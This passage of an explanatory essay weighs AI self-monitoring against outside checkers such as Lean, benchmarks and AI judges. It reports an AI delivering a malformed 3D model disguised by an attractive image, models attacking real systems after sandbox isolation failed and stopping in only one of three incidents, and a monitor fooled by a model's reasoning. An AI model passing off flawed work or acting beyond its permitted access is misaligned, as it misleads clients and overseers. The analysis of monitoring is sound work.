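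Johnson and colleagues propose two ways to train a model to choose good strategies. One is to reward it only when both its strategy and its output are good. The other is to train it first to recognise when a strategy such as deferring to an expert is appropriate, and then to carry it out. Both methods require someone to decide which strategy was right, and on an intractable problem people may disagree about the strategy as much as about the answer. Johnson and colleagues also think that no amount of training might be enough, and that models might need a different design, for example with built-in points at which the system pauses to assess its confidence. They make these proposals in an opinion article and have not tested them.

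### Leaving the checking to others

If outside tests can catch an agent's errors, developers may not need to build self-monitoring into the agent.

Mathematics has the best outside checkers. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so readers mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. An AI system could be very overconfident about such a proof without misleading anyone, because Lean would reject a faulty step.

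Good benchmarks can serve the same purpose in research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known kinds of bad model behaviour, such as deception. The agents could test each idea against public benchmarks, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to larger models. Chen and colleagues contrast this with research that is hard to supervise, where people may overlook an agent's errors because their own judgement is flawed.

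Many other areas have no comparable checker. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests on freelance projects, including architectural design. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model alongside an attractive bathroom picture that it had made with an image generator. Anyone who checked only the picture would have approved the work. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

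Using AI as the checker also raises the problem of independence. If a monitor relies on the actor's account of what is happening, it has no independent evidence on that point. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. Its newest live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

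Outside safeguards can also fail. The models in the cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if that isolation had worked. Once it failed, the only check left was the model's own recognition that it was attacking a real system, and that recognition made the model stop in only one of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.
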